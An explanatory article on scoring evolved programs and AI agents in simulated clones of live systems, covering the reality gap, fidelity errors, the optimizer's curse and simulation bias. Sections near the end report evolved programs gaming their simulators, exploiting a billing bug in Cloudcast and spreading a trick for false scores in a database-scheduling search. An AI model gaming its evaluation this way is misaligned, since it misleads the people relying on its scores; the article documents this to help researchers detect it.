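# Testing evolved agents in a simulated clone of a live computing environment

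## What does it mean to test an evolved agent in a clone of a live system?

An evolved agent is a program, control policy or AI agent produced by a search that generates many variants, scores each one, and builds new variants from those that scored best. The agent is meant to work eventually in a live environment, which is a running computer system with real users, data and load. A single search may score hundreds of variants, and the live environment is usually a poor place to do that. Engineers often score them instead in a clone, which is a simulator, rebuilt copy or replay system that reproduces the live environment for testing. A high score in the clone matters only if the improvement also appears in the live environment.

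### The evolutionary loop

Take a database as the example. A database keeps its data on disk in fixed-size blocks, or pages, and holds copies of some pages in memory, because reading from memory is much faster. Memory is limited. When it is full and a query needs a page that is not there, some other page has to go, and the rule that picks the page is the eviction policy. Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, define such a policy as a function:

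f : (P, r) → p_victim

Here P is the set of pages in memory, r is a request for a page not in P, and p_victim is the page to evict. Each page in P has metadata, such as how often queries have used it recently and whether it is "dirty", meaning changed since it was last written to disk.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a simple default policy for choosing which page to evict from memory. *Evolution of Buffer Management in Database Systems* (2025) describes the pages in memory as a circle, each with a usage count that goes up when a query touches the page. The database moves a pointer around the circle, subtracting one from each count above zero, until it reaches a page whose count is zero, which it evicts. This works well when recently used pages are likely to be used again, but badly when a query reads a large table from end to end, since that fills memory with pages that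 few queries will use again.

Better policies exist, but the best one depends on the workload. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran 17 caching algorithms on 106 recorded storage workloads, each from a different customer, and no algorithm performed best on even half of them. Writing a policy by hand for every workload would take far too long, which is the usual argument for searching for policies automatically.

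The search begins by generating candidate variants to score. In recent work, a large language model writes them. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, gave a language model a description of the task, a list of the facts a policy could use, and two textbook policies to start from (evict the least recently used item, and evict the least frequently used item). Their cache held blocks of storage rather than database pages, but the problem is the same. The model wrote 25 new policies in each round.

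The search then runs each candidate on a workload and gives it a score, called its fitness. For a cache, the obvious choice of score is the hit rate, the share of requests for data that is already in memory. A search's scenario suite is the set of starting states, workloads and tasks on which it scores its candidates. The suite may be large, or it may be a single recorded workload, as it was here.

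After each round, Dwivedula and colleagues kept only the two policies with the best scores so far and gave them to the language model as examples, and the model wrote 25 variations on them. A variation can change a threshold, combine two policies, or add a new idea. In the PostgreSQL search by Cheng and colleagues, for instance, the best evolved policy favors evicting clean pages, because a dirty page needs a slow write to disk before it can leave memory. After 20 rounds, Dwivedula and colleagues had 500 candidates and took the one with the highest fitness as the result.

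The loop selects candidates by score alone, without checking whether they are sensible ways to run a cache, so where they are scored matters a great deal.

### Programs and AI agents

Some evolved agents are ordinary programs, such as an eviction policy or the data-center scheduler that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found. Others are AI agents, which are language models that take actions, such as editing files or clicking through a website, to complete a task. The same loop can change an AI agent in at least three places.

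One part of an agent that can evolve is the code around its language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with a single simple programming agent. In each iteration, an agent from a growing archive read the logs of its own test results, then proposed and made a change to its own code. The new version attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Even low scorers had some chance of being chosen for further changes, since a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one later. Over 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model stayed the same.

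The search can also change an agent's prompt, the written instructions the model receives. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that rewrites prompts and keeps any candidate with the top score on at least one training task. A search that always builds on the single best prompt tends to get stuck on one strategy.

Finally, the search can change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An evolution strategy creates a population of altered copies of the model, each with weights θ + σε, where θ is the original weights, ε is random noise drawn for that copy, and σ sets the size of the noise. It scores each copy and uses the scores to estimate which way to move θ. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies this method to models with billions of weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports recent success with 30 copies per step, although researchers had long assumed that the method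 needed thousands.

These searches work quite differently, but they have the same weakness for testing, because each one selects for whatever raises the score in the environment where agents are scored.

### Why scoring moves off the live system

Testing on the real system is often too slow. Scoring one eviction policy on PostgreSQL itself takes more than an hour, and a search needs hundreds of scores. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran searches on ten problems in computer systems and say that a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. Most of their searches took a few hours and cost no more than a few tens of dollars. Simulators also help, they add, because the code of a real system is often too large for a language model to take in at once.

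A bad candidate can also do harm. Most variants in a search are worse than what is already running, and some are much worse. A poor eviction policy on a live database slows down every customer's queries, and a confused booking agent on a live travel site books real rooms. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) warns that robots can damage their hardware and injure bystanders, especially early in a search, when controllers are at their worst. For some work, live trials are hardly conceivable. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists emergency-room triage and nuclear safety monitoring among the jobs that have no public test environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites data privacy as another obstacle.

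Even a fast and harmless live system keeps changing. To compare two candidates fairly, a tester needs to start both from the same state. If one eviction policy runs at noon and the other at midnight, the difference in their scores reflects the load as well as the policies. Benchmarks that use live websites have similar problems. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one such benchmark, and that changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in another out of date. An agent's score on these benchmarks can fall even if the agent hasn't changed. With a clone, the tester can restore exactly the same starting state before every trial.

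### Four kinds of clone

The oldest approach is to write a simulator from a model of the system. The programmer decides which parts of the system matter, writes rules for how they behave, and leaves out the rest. Computer networks are often simulated this way. Cheng and colleagues used the network simulator ns-3 to search for better congestion control, the rules that set how fast a computer sends data into a busy network. They wanted high throughput and short queues, and 100 iterations of the search took about an hour.

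A rebuilt copy is closer to the original because it is working software that an agent can operate in the same way. *WebHarbor* contains 153 rebuilt websites with their own databases, pages and login screens. AI coding agents wrote the sites, and human reviewers compared them with the originals and tried out the tasks. Nobody could rebuild all of Amazon, so the builders started from a list of tasks and reconstructed the pages, data and functions those tasks require. An agent can buy something in the copy, and the tester then resets the site to erase the purchase.

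Trace replay uses a recording of what happened in the live environment. Dwivedula and colleagues tested their evolved caching policies in a cache simulator, never on live requests. They fed each candidate week-long logs of real storage requests from virtual machines, in order, with the cache set to a tenth of the size of the data in the log.

Many clones mix these approaches. For example, the PostgreSQL simulator of Cheng and colleagues runs a trace of page requests through a written model of the database's memory, in which a random read takes 100 microseconds and evicting a dirty page takes 200.

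In the newest kind of clone, a language model simulates the environment. In *OccuBench*, Hu and colleagues give a model a description of a system, such as a hotel's revenue-management system, with its pricing rules, starting room inventory and accepted commands. When the agent under test issues a command, the model writes the response that the hotel's software would plausibly return. Because there is no actual hotel software, the number of rooms left exists only in the text of the conversation, and the model has to keep it consistent from one response to the next. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which the model must look up the current state in a structured record, along with knowledge from real traces, before it answers. A language model can also simulate a system's users. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), one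 model simulates both the software tools and the user who makes the requests.

This last method lets developers easily clone almost anything covered in a language model's training data. But the clone's behavior depends on what the model learned from that data, while in a rebuilt website a programmer can at least read the code that handles a purchase.

### The four parts of an environment

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, describes an environment by four parts: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the state changes after an action, and how success is scored. This description fits all four kinds of clone and the live environments behind them. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these parts to sort the ways in which an AI agent's test environment can differ from the real one. The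 table applies the four parts to the eviction policy and to an agent that shops on a website.

| Part | Eviction policy | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The requested page, plus usage counts and dirty flags for pages in memory | The user's request and the web page on the screen |
| Action | Choose a page to evict | Click, type, scroll or submit a form |
| State change | The chosen page leaves memory, the requested one arrives, and the disk takes time to respond | The cart fills, the stock falls and a new page loads |
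| Score | Hit rate, or time spent waiting for the disk | Whether the correct order exists at the end |

Observation and state are separate because an agent rarely sees everything. PostgreSQL's default policy receives usage counts but not a running query's progress through a large table, which would help predict which pages the query will need next. In the formal version that Li and colleagues give, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) determines the next state s′. The agent receives only an observation of that state. The probabilities matter in practice because the same action in the same visible situation can turn out differently, for example if a disk is busy or another customer has just bought the last item.

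### Simulated fitness, live fitness and transfer

An agent's simulated fitness is its score in the clone, and its live fitness is its score on the same measure in the live environment. Liu and colleagues define the gap for an agent π as the difference between the two:

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s is the score in simulation and ψ_r the score in reality. A positive G means that the clone made the agent look better than it is.

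The term fidelity gap is broader and covers any difference between how the clone and the live environment respond to the same agent, whether or not the difference affects the score. A simulator in which every random read takes exactly 100 microseconds has a fidelity gap because read times on real disks vary, even if an eviction policy reaches the same hit rate in both environments.

Transfer concerns improvement. A candidate normally has to replace an incumbent, the agent or policy now running in the live environment, and a gain transfers if the candidate's advantage in the clone appears in the live environment too. From the definition of G it follows that:

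live gain = simulated gain − [G(candidate) − G(incumbent)]

A clone can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, provided it is wrong by about the same amount for each agent being compared. Suppose the incumbent has a hit rate of 80% in the clone and the candidate has 86%, a gain of six points. If their live hit rates are 70% and 76%, the clone's figures were ten points too high for both agents, but the six-point gain remains. If the candidate reaches only 69% in the live environment, its clone figure was 17 points too high, and the six-point gain becomes a one-point loss.

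Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who breed robot controllers by the same loop, ran into this problem in the 1990s and named it the reality gap. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) quotes an earlier warning by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that programs which work well on simulated robots were nearly certain to "completely fail on real robots". The failure is often only partial, but it can be large. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) reports that the best walking controllers evolved for a four-legged robot covered an average of 1,294 millimeters in ten simulated seconds and 411 millimeters on the real machine.

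## Why does a clone behave differently from the system it copies?

The builders of a clone can reproduce only what they know about the live environment, and they leave out some of that to keep the clone fast, safe and easy to reset. The differences can affect any of the four parts of an environment: observation, action, state change and score. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts the problems of robots and other learned controllers by these parts, and Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026 that developers of AI agents do the same. They argue that developers keep rediscovering, one at a time, problems that robotics researchers have already named and found remedies for. The proposal is mostly a plan for future research and gives detailed figures for only one of the four parts, but it works well as a checklist.

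### What the agent observes

Test websites usually lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of real ones, and *WebForge* (2026) warns that this makes agents look more robust than they are. Two of the three common failures that *BrowserArena* (2025) examines on live sites involve pop-up banners and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors). *WAREX* (2025) added faults like these to existing simulated sites. When a deceptive pop-up appeared, even the most careful of the three models tested, all since superseded, clicked on it in 87% of tasks.

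The requests an agent receives also differ. Test requests are mostly in clean English, whereas real users make typos, add irrelevant details and write in many languages. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-5's error rate in calling software tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English. A difference in what an agent observes can therefore cause a faulty action, so the four parts overlap in practice.

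A simulator may also give an agent the complete state of the environment when the live system would reveal only part of it. It can also reveal less than the live system, as Cheng and colleagues' first PostgreSQL simulator did. That simulator closely copied the database's code for managing pages in memory, which does not track a query's progress through a table. A policy in the real database can get this information from another component, and the best existing policy depends on it. Candidates in the simulator could not get it, so the search got stuck on weaker policies.

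### What the agent can do

Clones of websites and apps often leave out the login. The mock web applications in *CUA-Gym* (2026), for instance, have the layout and main features of the originals but no accounts or passwords. *AgentHeal* (2026) lists login walls, multi-factor authentication, expired sessions and regional blocks among the barriers on the live web. A search in a clone without these barriers doesn't select for agents that can handle them. It may also favor agents that rely on actions the live system would not permit, such as opening another user's file.

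Builders often remove obstacles such as CAPTCHAs from a clone so that they can compare agents fairly. *WebArena* (2023), an early set of self-contained test websites, does this, so its results don't show how well the agents would do on the live web.

The tools can also differ. A test environment may offer a few distinct tools, while a live system has several that overlap or have nearly the same name. Some actions exist only in the clone. When Cheng and colleagues loosened the rules of their simulator to encourage more varied ideas, early versions let a policy examine every page in memory before each eviction. This is unrealistic in PostgreSQL, where memory can hold millions of pages and each eviction has to be quick.

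In most simulators, an action also takes effect at once. Suppose a shopping agent clicks "buy" again whenever it sees no change. This habit does no harm in a clone that responds instantly, because the agent never has a reason to click twice. On a slow live site, it could place two orders.

### How the state changes

Many of the hardest differences to remove come from other work running at the same time in the live system. For example, a textbook caching policy is to evict the least recently used page. An exact version keeps all pages in a list ordered by last use and moves a page to the front on every access. If many queries run at once, each has to lock the list before changing it, and the others wait. According to *Evolution of Buffer Management in Database Systems*, PostgreSQL avoids the exact version for this reason. A simulator that handles one request at a time and reports only the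 hit rate leaves out this waiting, which is the policy's main drawback.

Caches and background jobs cause similar problems. In a separate search, Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for choosing a database's indexes, which are lookup structures that help it find rows quickly. They timed queries on PostgreSQL, but the timings often varied more between identical runs than between algorithms, because queries pushed each other's data out of memory and background processes such as snapshotting interfered. Taking the median of several runs did not help enough, so in the final procedure they warmed up and timed each query on its own. This made the measurements reliable, but it also removed the competition between queries that occurs in a busy live database.

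Live systems also fail in ways that clones rarely do. A tool may time out, work only on the second attempt, or return part of an answer. *WAREX* found that agents struggled with network errors in particular, and that smaller text-only models had trouble detecting when a button on the page was broken.

### Details that simulators leave out for speed

Some differences arise because developers deliberately simplify their simulators. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists simplifications that the developers of ten computer-system simulators have documented. In FlexFlow, which simulates neural network training on several processors, data always travels at the connection's full speed. SimGrid, which simulates networked computers, leaves out the gradual increase in speed at the start of an internet connection. FireSim's simulated disk stores data correctly but does not reproduce a real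 disk's timing.

The usual reason is speed. ASTRA-sim 2.0 simulates the training of an AI model on many processors, which constantly exchange data. Won, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *ASTRA-sim2.0*, replaced a detailed simulation of the network with one formula:

time = (link latency × hops) + message size / link bandwidth

Here latency is the fixed delay on each link, and the number of hops is the number of links on the route. The formula has no term for congestion, so it predicts the same travel time on a crowded link as on an empty one. This simplification cut the time for a test with 64 processors from 21.42 minutes to 1.70 seconds. Won and colleagues thought the trade-off worthwhile because the standard communication patterns in training avoid congestion on the networks they studied. Compared with real machines containing 4 and 16 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, the formula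 was off by 5% on average. They also warned that the method may have limitations on networks with congestion.

A clone sometimes leaves out detail because capturing it would take too many measurements. *Vidur* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) simulates a server that runs a language model for many users at once. For each request, the server stores intermediate results for the text so far and rereads them to produce the next word. The time this takes depends on the length of every request in the batch, and measuring every combination of lengths is infeasible. *Vidur* therefore estimates the time from the total amount of stored data alone. This works because reading the data takes most of the time, although some GPU code also slows down when one request is much longer than the others, which the total doesn't capture.

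Small timing errors can still build up. New requests join the batch as others finish, so an error in a predicted finishing time changes which requests the simulated server processes together next. In Vidur's tests at 85% of the server's capacity, the predicted delay was nearly always within 5% of the real one. Closer to full capacity, a slight increase in load or processing time makes the queue grow quickly, so the simulated server can be overloaded when the real one is not, or vice versa.

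A simulator can also leave out steps that seem irrelevant to the question. *APEX* (Lin, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of dividing a language model's work among chips. It omits the steps that split text into tokens and encode their order, since these matter little to how the work is divided. With fewer operations, the simulator has fewer plans to search and runs faster. The omission might matter, though, to someone who wanted to speed up the handling of text.

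### Hidden rules and outside services

Anyone who clones another company's service faces a different problem, because the code that decides how the service responds is private. Documentation only partly makes up for this. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half successful and half failed. Tools simulated from the documentation alone reached an F1 score, a measure of agreement with the real outcomes, of 53.3%. They often rejected valid requests because of restrictions that the real tools don't have, and they returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes. Responses were roughly three times as similar to the real ones when the simulation also used records of how the tools behave.

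*ClawEnvKit* (2026) is more optimistic about simulated services. It argues that an agent's main skills, such as choosing a tool and filling in the parameters, depend on the interface and not on the server behind it, so a simulated service that accepts the same commands and returns answers in the same format should test the same skills. It also makes a quarter of the calls fail to test how agents recover from errors. The argument is reasonable for simple commands, such as sending an email with a valid address. It is less convincing when the server has rules that the interface does not show, because the agent then has to interpret a refusal and find another way. The Lark results suggest that simulated refusals can be quite unlike real ones.

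Server owners often can't allow the obvious remedy either, which is to send the real server many requests and record its answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) explains that its 281 tools are simulated versions of a company's own because the live tools limit the number of requests, a test could alter real customer data, and there is often no separate copy to test on.

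Many services also depend on other companies' services. In *CUA-Gym*, features such as payment processing and push notifications are stubs, small pieces of code that always give the same answer. An agent can complete a purchase there without seeing a bank decline the card or ask the user for confirmation.

### What the score leaves out

A clone can respond exactly as the live environment does and still give a misleading score. A cache's hit rate doesn't measure the delay each eviction causes. In PostgreSQL, writing a dirty page to disk takes about ten times as long as reading the next page in sequence, so two policies with the same hit rate can keep users waiting for very different lengths of time. Cheng and colleagues learned this by running evolved policies in the real database, then added waiting time to the simulator's score.

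Their index search had a similar problem. It first used the database's own estimate of how much work a query would take, which is much faster to get than a real timing. But the estimate counts every page as a disk read, even when the page is already in memory, and its fixed weights don't suit modern solid-state drives. Minimizing this estimate may therefore do little to make queries faster.

For AI agents, the missing costs are often money and time. If a clone checks only whether the correct order exists at the end, a shopping agent that pays for fifty price lookups scores the same as one that pays for a single lookup. Liu and colleagues suggest including these costs in the score. They also cite experiments in which changing the costs and rewards hurt agents' performance more than changing the other parts of the environment.

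### Copying a website from the outside

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which several of these causes combine. Given a real website's address, the system rebuilds the site automatically. An AI agent explores the site in a browser and saves the page structure, styles, images and fonts. It also records how the page looks before and after each action, such as opening a menu. From these observations it writes a local website with working pages and a database that a tester can reset. The agent can't see the private code on the original server, so it has to infer the site's rules from what it observed.

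The agent checks its own work, and then a second AI agent, the verifier, checks it independently. The verifier cannot edit the copy, but it operates it in a browser and compares the results with the recorded observations. When it finds a problem, the first agent repairs the copy if the observations show what should have happened, and otherwise returns to the original site to look again. The system has copied 244 websites. For the 84 with cost records, the model cost averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some expenses.

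The first agent's own checks had passed in 219 of 229 pairs of reports, but the verifier found discrepancies backed by specific evidence in 39 of those 219, spread over 22 sites. The discrepancies involved appearance, interactions, saved data and missing images. These figures don't give a reliable rate of missed errors, because in most pairs the two agents may have examined different versions or run different checks. Xie and colleagues could confirm that the two reports were closely matched in only one case, a copy of the site Stashmedia. The first agent reported no broken images on 25 pages, but the verifier found broken images and requests to outside servers on three archive pages of the same copy.

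Xie and colleagues then compared their copies of five websites with the copies of the same sites in *WebHarbor*, which people and AI coding agents had built together. Three people judged which copy looked closer to 14 saved pages from the original sites, without knowing who had made each copy. To compare behavior, the researchers ran 30 tests of functions such as searching, filling in forms and saving changes, with the internet disconnected.

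| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity (1 = identical) | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| Structural similarity of the images (1 = identical) | 0.790 | 0.626 |
| Overlap of the text (1 = identical) | 0.854 | 0.262 |
| Pages judged closer to the original (2 ties) | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

The text scores are less reliable than the others because JavaScript was off when the originals' text was collected and on for the copies. Two of the five sites also had display errors in the saved originals, but WebAnything still led on structural similarity with those sites excluded. Its copies clearly looked more like the real sites but passed fewer interaction tests. Most of the shortfall came from tests that could not run, for example because a function was missing. Of the 20 tests that ran on WebAnything's copies, 19 passed.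 One known defect is that its copy of the Cambridge Dictionary does not indicate when a word has no entry.

A difference of four tests out of 30 is modest, and WebAnything sometimes does better on behavior. On a separate set of five sites, copies from its collection passed 29 of 33 tests, while those from VeriEnv, another automated system, passed 21. On LinkedIn, one of those five sites, though, the WebAnything copy again looked closer to the original but passed one test fewer.

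A clone can look like the original system but respond differently, so a tester has to measure both appearance and responses. One screenshot is enough to show how a search page looks, but to respond correctly, the clone needs a rule for every word someone might type, including words nobody tried while exploring the original.

### Changes after the copy

Even a perfect copy of today's system would gradually become inaccurate. *WebForge* cites a study in which 12% of a sample of tasks on real websites had expired within a year. The developers of *CAP* (2026), a benchmark that runs on live sites, expect layouts, content and features to keep changing, while a clone stays the same and falls behind. The important changes to a site often happen over long periods, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out, so measuring their effect directly would take repeated experiments over months or years. (Some test suites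 include several versions of the same site instead.)

Updating a copy is difficult too. Xie and colleagues tried to compare copies with 12 current pages, but they couldn't reach eight of the live pages because the sites blocked access or showed a login or public landing page instead. The live weather site had switched to Hong Kong, while the copy still showed New York.

A harmless simplification can become a problem when people start using the system differently. ASTRA-sim's simple network formula suited training, which involves very large messages. Running a finished model for users involves smaller messages, for which short delays matter more. *ASTRA-sim 3.0* (Won, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds much of the detail that earlier versions lacked, such as the many small steps and waits involved when one GPU writes to another's memory. To show why this detail is needed, the paper compares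 two ways of sending data. One uses the full bandwidth but has to synchronize the GPUs before and after, while the other skips the synchronization but uses only half the bandwidth. On a link of 256 GiB per second, the full-bandwidth method becomes faster at about 512 KiB if the delay is assumed to be 0.5 microseconds, but only at about 2 MiB if it is assumed to be 5 microseconds.

Finally, the agent can change the live environment. Suppose an evolved program sends each incoming request to the least busy of several servers. One copy works well in a clone, but if a hundred copies go live and all read the same load report, they may all send their requests to the same server and overload it. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) studies a similar effect of navigation apps by simulating drivers who choose between two routes. As more drivers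 follow the app's recommendations, travel time rises on one route and falls on the other, which a test with a single car would miss.

Other people also react to agents. Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or refuse access when they suspect automation, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) predicts more such restrictions as web agents become common. A clone made before the agents arrived cannot include these reactions. Neither can a recording, because it contains only what happened while the incumbent was running.

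## When does an error in the clone select the wrong agent?

A clone always differs from the live environment in some way, but many differences have no effect on which agent a search selects. To separate the harmful errors from the harmless ones, write the simulated fitness of a candidate a as

S(a) = L(a) + b + e(a)

where L(a) is the candidate's live fitness, b is an error that the clone adds to every candidate's score, and e(a) is a further error that applies to candidate a in particular. The gap G(a) between simulated and live fitness is then b + e(a).

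### Shared and candidate-specific error

A search has to decide which of two candidates is better. For candidates a and c,

S(a) − S(c) = L(a) − L(c) + e(a) − e(c)

and the shared error b has canceled out. This is why a clone that overstates two hit rates by ten points each can still show the right gain.

Errors that affect agents differently do not cancel when their scores are compared, so they can make the worse agent look better. Suppose two eviction policies have live hit rates of 70% and 66%, and the clone adds 12 points to both because it gives them too much memory. The clone's workload also leaves out queries that read a large table from end to end. In the live database, these queries lower the 66% policy's hit rate by six points but don't affect the other policy. Without them, the worse policy scores 84% in the clone and the better one scores 82%, so the search keeps the worse policy.

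The order reverses only when the difference between the two candidperspecific errors is larger than the better agent's lead in the live environment. A six-point difference would not have changed the order if the better policy had led by ten points. Late in a search, though, most new candidates are small edits of good ones and perform about equally well, so a small error can determine which ones are kept. Some candidate-specific errors don't change the ranking, however large they are. For example, a clone that doubled every difference between candidates would badly overstate the gains but still rank the candidates correctly.

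### The optimizer's curse

Even if the specific errors average zero, so that the clone favors no candidate in advance, the winner's score is too high on average. Let w be the candidate with the highest simulated fitness and t the one with the highest live fitness. Since w won, S(w) is at least S(t). Over many repetitions with fresh errors, S(t) averages L(t) + b, because t is chosen by its live fitness and its specific errors average zero. L(t) is at least L(w), so S(w) averages at least L(w) + b. The winner's specific error therefore averages at least zero, and that average is positive whenever errors influence who wins.

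The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Most winning candidates win partly because they are good and partly because they are lucky. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

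| Spacing between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave much smaller overestimates, such as 0.22 at a spacing of 1, because of a mistake in its simulation. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when it doesn't matter which one is chosen. A search can therefore produce an inflated score without a bad choice, or the reverse.

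A search scores far more than three candidates. To see what that does, assume that live fitness varies among candidates along a normal curve with variance var L, and that the specific errors follow another normal curve with variance var e and are independent of live fitness. Simulated scores then have variance var L + var e. If the candidates are also independent of one another, the winner's expected simulated lead over the average candidate is

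√(var L + var e) × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Only part of this lead is real. Among candidates with a given simulated lead, the average live lead is smaller by the factor

var L / (var L + var e)

and the same factor applies to the winner. The table works this out for var L = var e = 1, when half of the lead is real.

| Candidates | m(n) | Winner's simulated lead | Winner's live lead | Live lead of the truly best candidate |
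|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 raises the simulated lead by about 1.04 and the live lead by about 0.52, which widens the gap between them from 1.77 to 2.29. Making the clone more accurate can help about as much as enlarging the search. If the standard deviation of the errors falls from 1 to 0.5, the winner among 100 candidates has an expected live lead of 2.24, nearly as large as that of the winner among 1,000 in the original clone.

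The usual remedy is to adjust high scores downward before acting on them. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains Smith and Winkler's Bayesian version, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about how much the options vary, then ranks the options by the result. In the example above, this halves every lead, which leaves the winner unchanged but lowers its expected live gain below 3.55.

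If some scores are less certain than others, the adjustment can also change the winner. In a comment on that article, a reader imagines ten boxes of coins, each labeled with a number. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels could be off by as much as 19, and the highest is 60. The sensible choice is the box marked 50. A similar choice arises in a search when a new candidate with one good run overtakes an incumbent that has had hundreds of runs. The adjustment requires estimates of var L and var e, but simulated scores alone reveal only their sum.

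### Errors that repeated runs do not remove

Part of e(a) is often random noise. For example, a simulator may draw arrival times at random, so the same program scores differently on each run. Averaging r runs divides the variance of this noise by r. The rest of e(a) is systematic. It is the same every time the clone runs that candidate, so averaging does not reduce it. Suppose var L is 1 and the noise and the systematic error each have a variance of 0.5. With one run per candidate, half of the winner's lead is real. With ten runs, the share rises to about 65%, and more runs cannot raise it above 67%.

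Noise in the scores can seriously mislead a search. In the search for network congestion control by Cheng and colleagues, the start times of the simulated data flows varied between runs within a 10-millisecond window. The search method GEPA, which first tests each proposal on a small sample of cases, rejected 89–97% of its proposals, probably including some good ones that scored badly by chance. Another method, ShinkaEvolve, periodically adds a summary of what has worked to later prompts, so an idea that scored well early by luck could keep being repeated. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median.

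In the test problem Cloudcast, a program plans cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that Cloudcast's simulator calculates the bill from the link data in the submitted plan instead of the network that the task supplies. A plan with wrong link data can therefore deliver everything and be billed a fraction of the true cost. Running the plan again doesn't reveal the error, because it produces exactly the same false bill. The researchers caught the error only by comparing the network in the plan with the real one.

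A simulator with no randomness gives the same score every time it runs the same agent. This shows only that the scores have no noise, not that they are accurate, but it can make the simulator look especially trustworthy.

### What offspring inherit

The calculation for 100 and 1,000 candidates assumed that they were independent. This is reasonable when a language model writes each program from scratch, but not in evolution, where each new candidate is a modified copy of an earlier one. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) includes this dependence in its general description of such searches, in which later candidates depend on earlier scores.

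The systematic part of e(a) can accumulate over generations, as real improvements do, because a child usually inherits the code that caused its parent's error. Each round of selection favors candidates whose errors raise their scores, and the next round builds on those candidates. Random error isn't inherited. If a program scored well because the simulated network happened to be quiet, network conditions are drawn again for its offspring.

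Oved and colleagues saw this in a search for ways to schedule database transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick to get a false score, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. Discarding the winner and taking the runner-up would not have helped. Agreement among the top candidates would not have been good evidence for their approach either, since they had copied it from each other. In three runs, programs using the trick filled the whole upper part of the archive, and the researchers had to leave those runs out of their final comparison.

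Inheritance also makes the number of candidates a poor guide to the size of the curse. A thousand closely related agents have fewer independent chances of a lucky error than a thousand unrelated ones, so the formula may overstate the inflation. But once one agent finds a rewarding error, the search concentrates on that error, which the formula does not account for.

### Simulation optimization bias

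Errors can also come from testing every candidate under too few conditions. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for robot controllers. They use a simulator with adjustable settings, such as masses, friction and delays, and assume that the true settings are unknown but follow some probability distribution. Training uses n settings drawn from that distribution. Let Ĵₙ(a) be a controller's average score on those n settings, and J(a) its expected score over the whole distribution. They define the simulation optimization bias as

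E[max Ĵₙ(a)] − max J(a)

where each maximum is over all possible controllers. It compares the best score that training appears to achieve, on average, with the best score that is actually possible.

To see where the bias comes from, suppose a disk is fast half the time and slow half the time. One policy scores 10 on a fast disk and 0 on a slow one, another scores 0 on a fast disk and 10 on a slow one, and a third scores 6 on both. The third is the best overall, with an expected score of 6 against 5 for the others. A search that tests on a single disk always selects a specialist that scores 10, which is 4 above the best expected score, so the bias is 4. With two randomly drawn disks, the search gets one of each kind half the time and correctly selects the third policy, which scores 6. Otherwise the disks are alike and it selects a specialist that scores 10. The average is 8, so the bias is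 2.

Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias is never negative and that, on average, it cannot grow as n increases. It cannot grow because a controller that has to suit n + 1 settings at once can't score higher than specialists tuned separately to each group of n. Unlike random noise, the bias can occur even in a simulator that is perfectly repeatable under every setting. It therefore helps to run a candidate on another disk, but not to rerun it on the same one.

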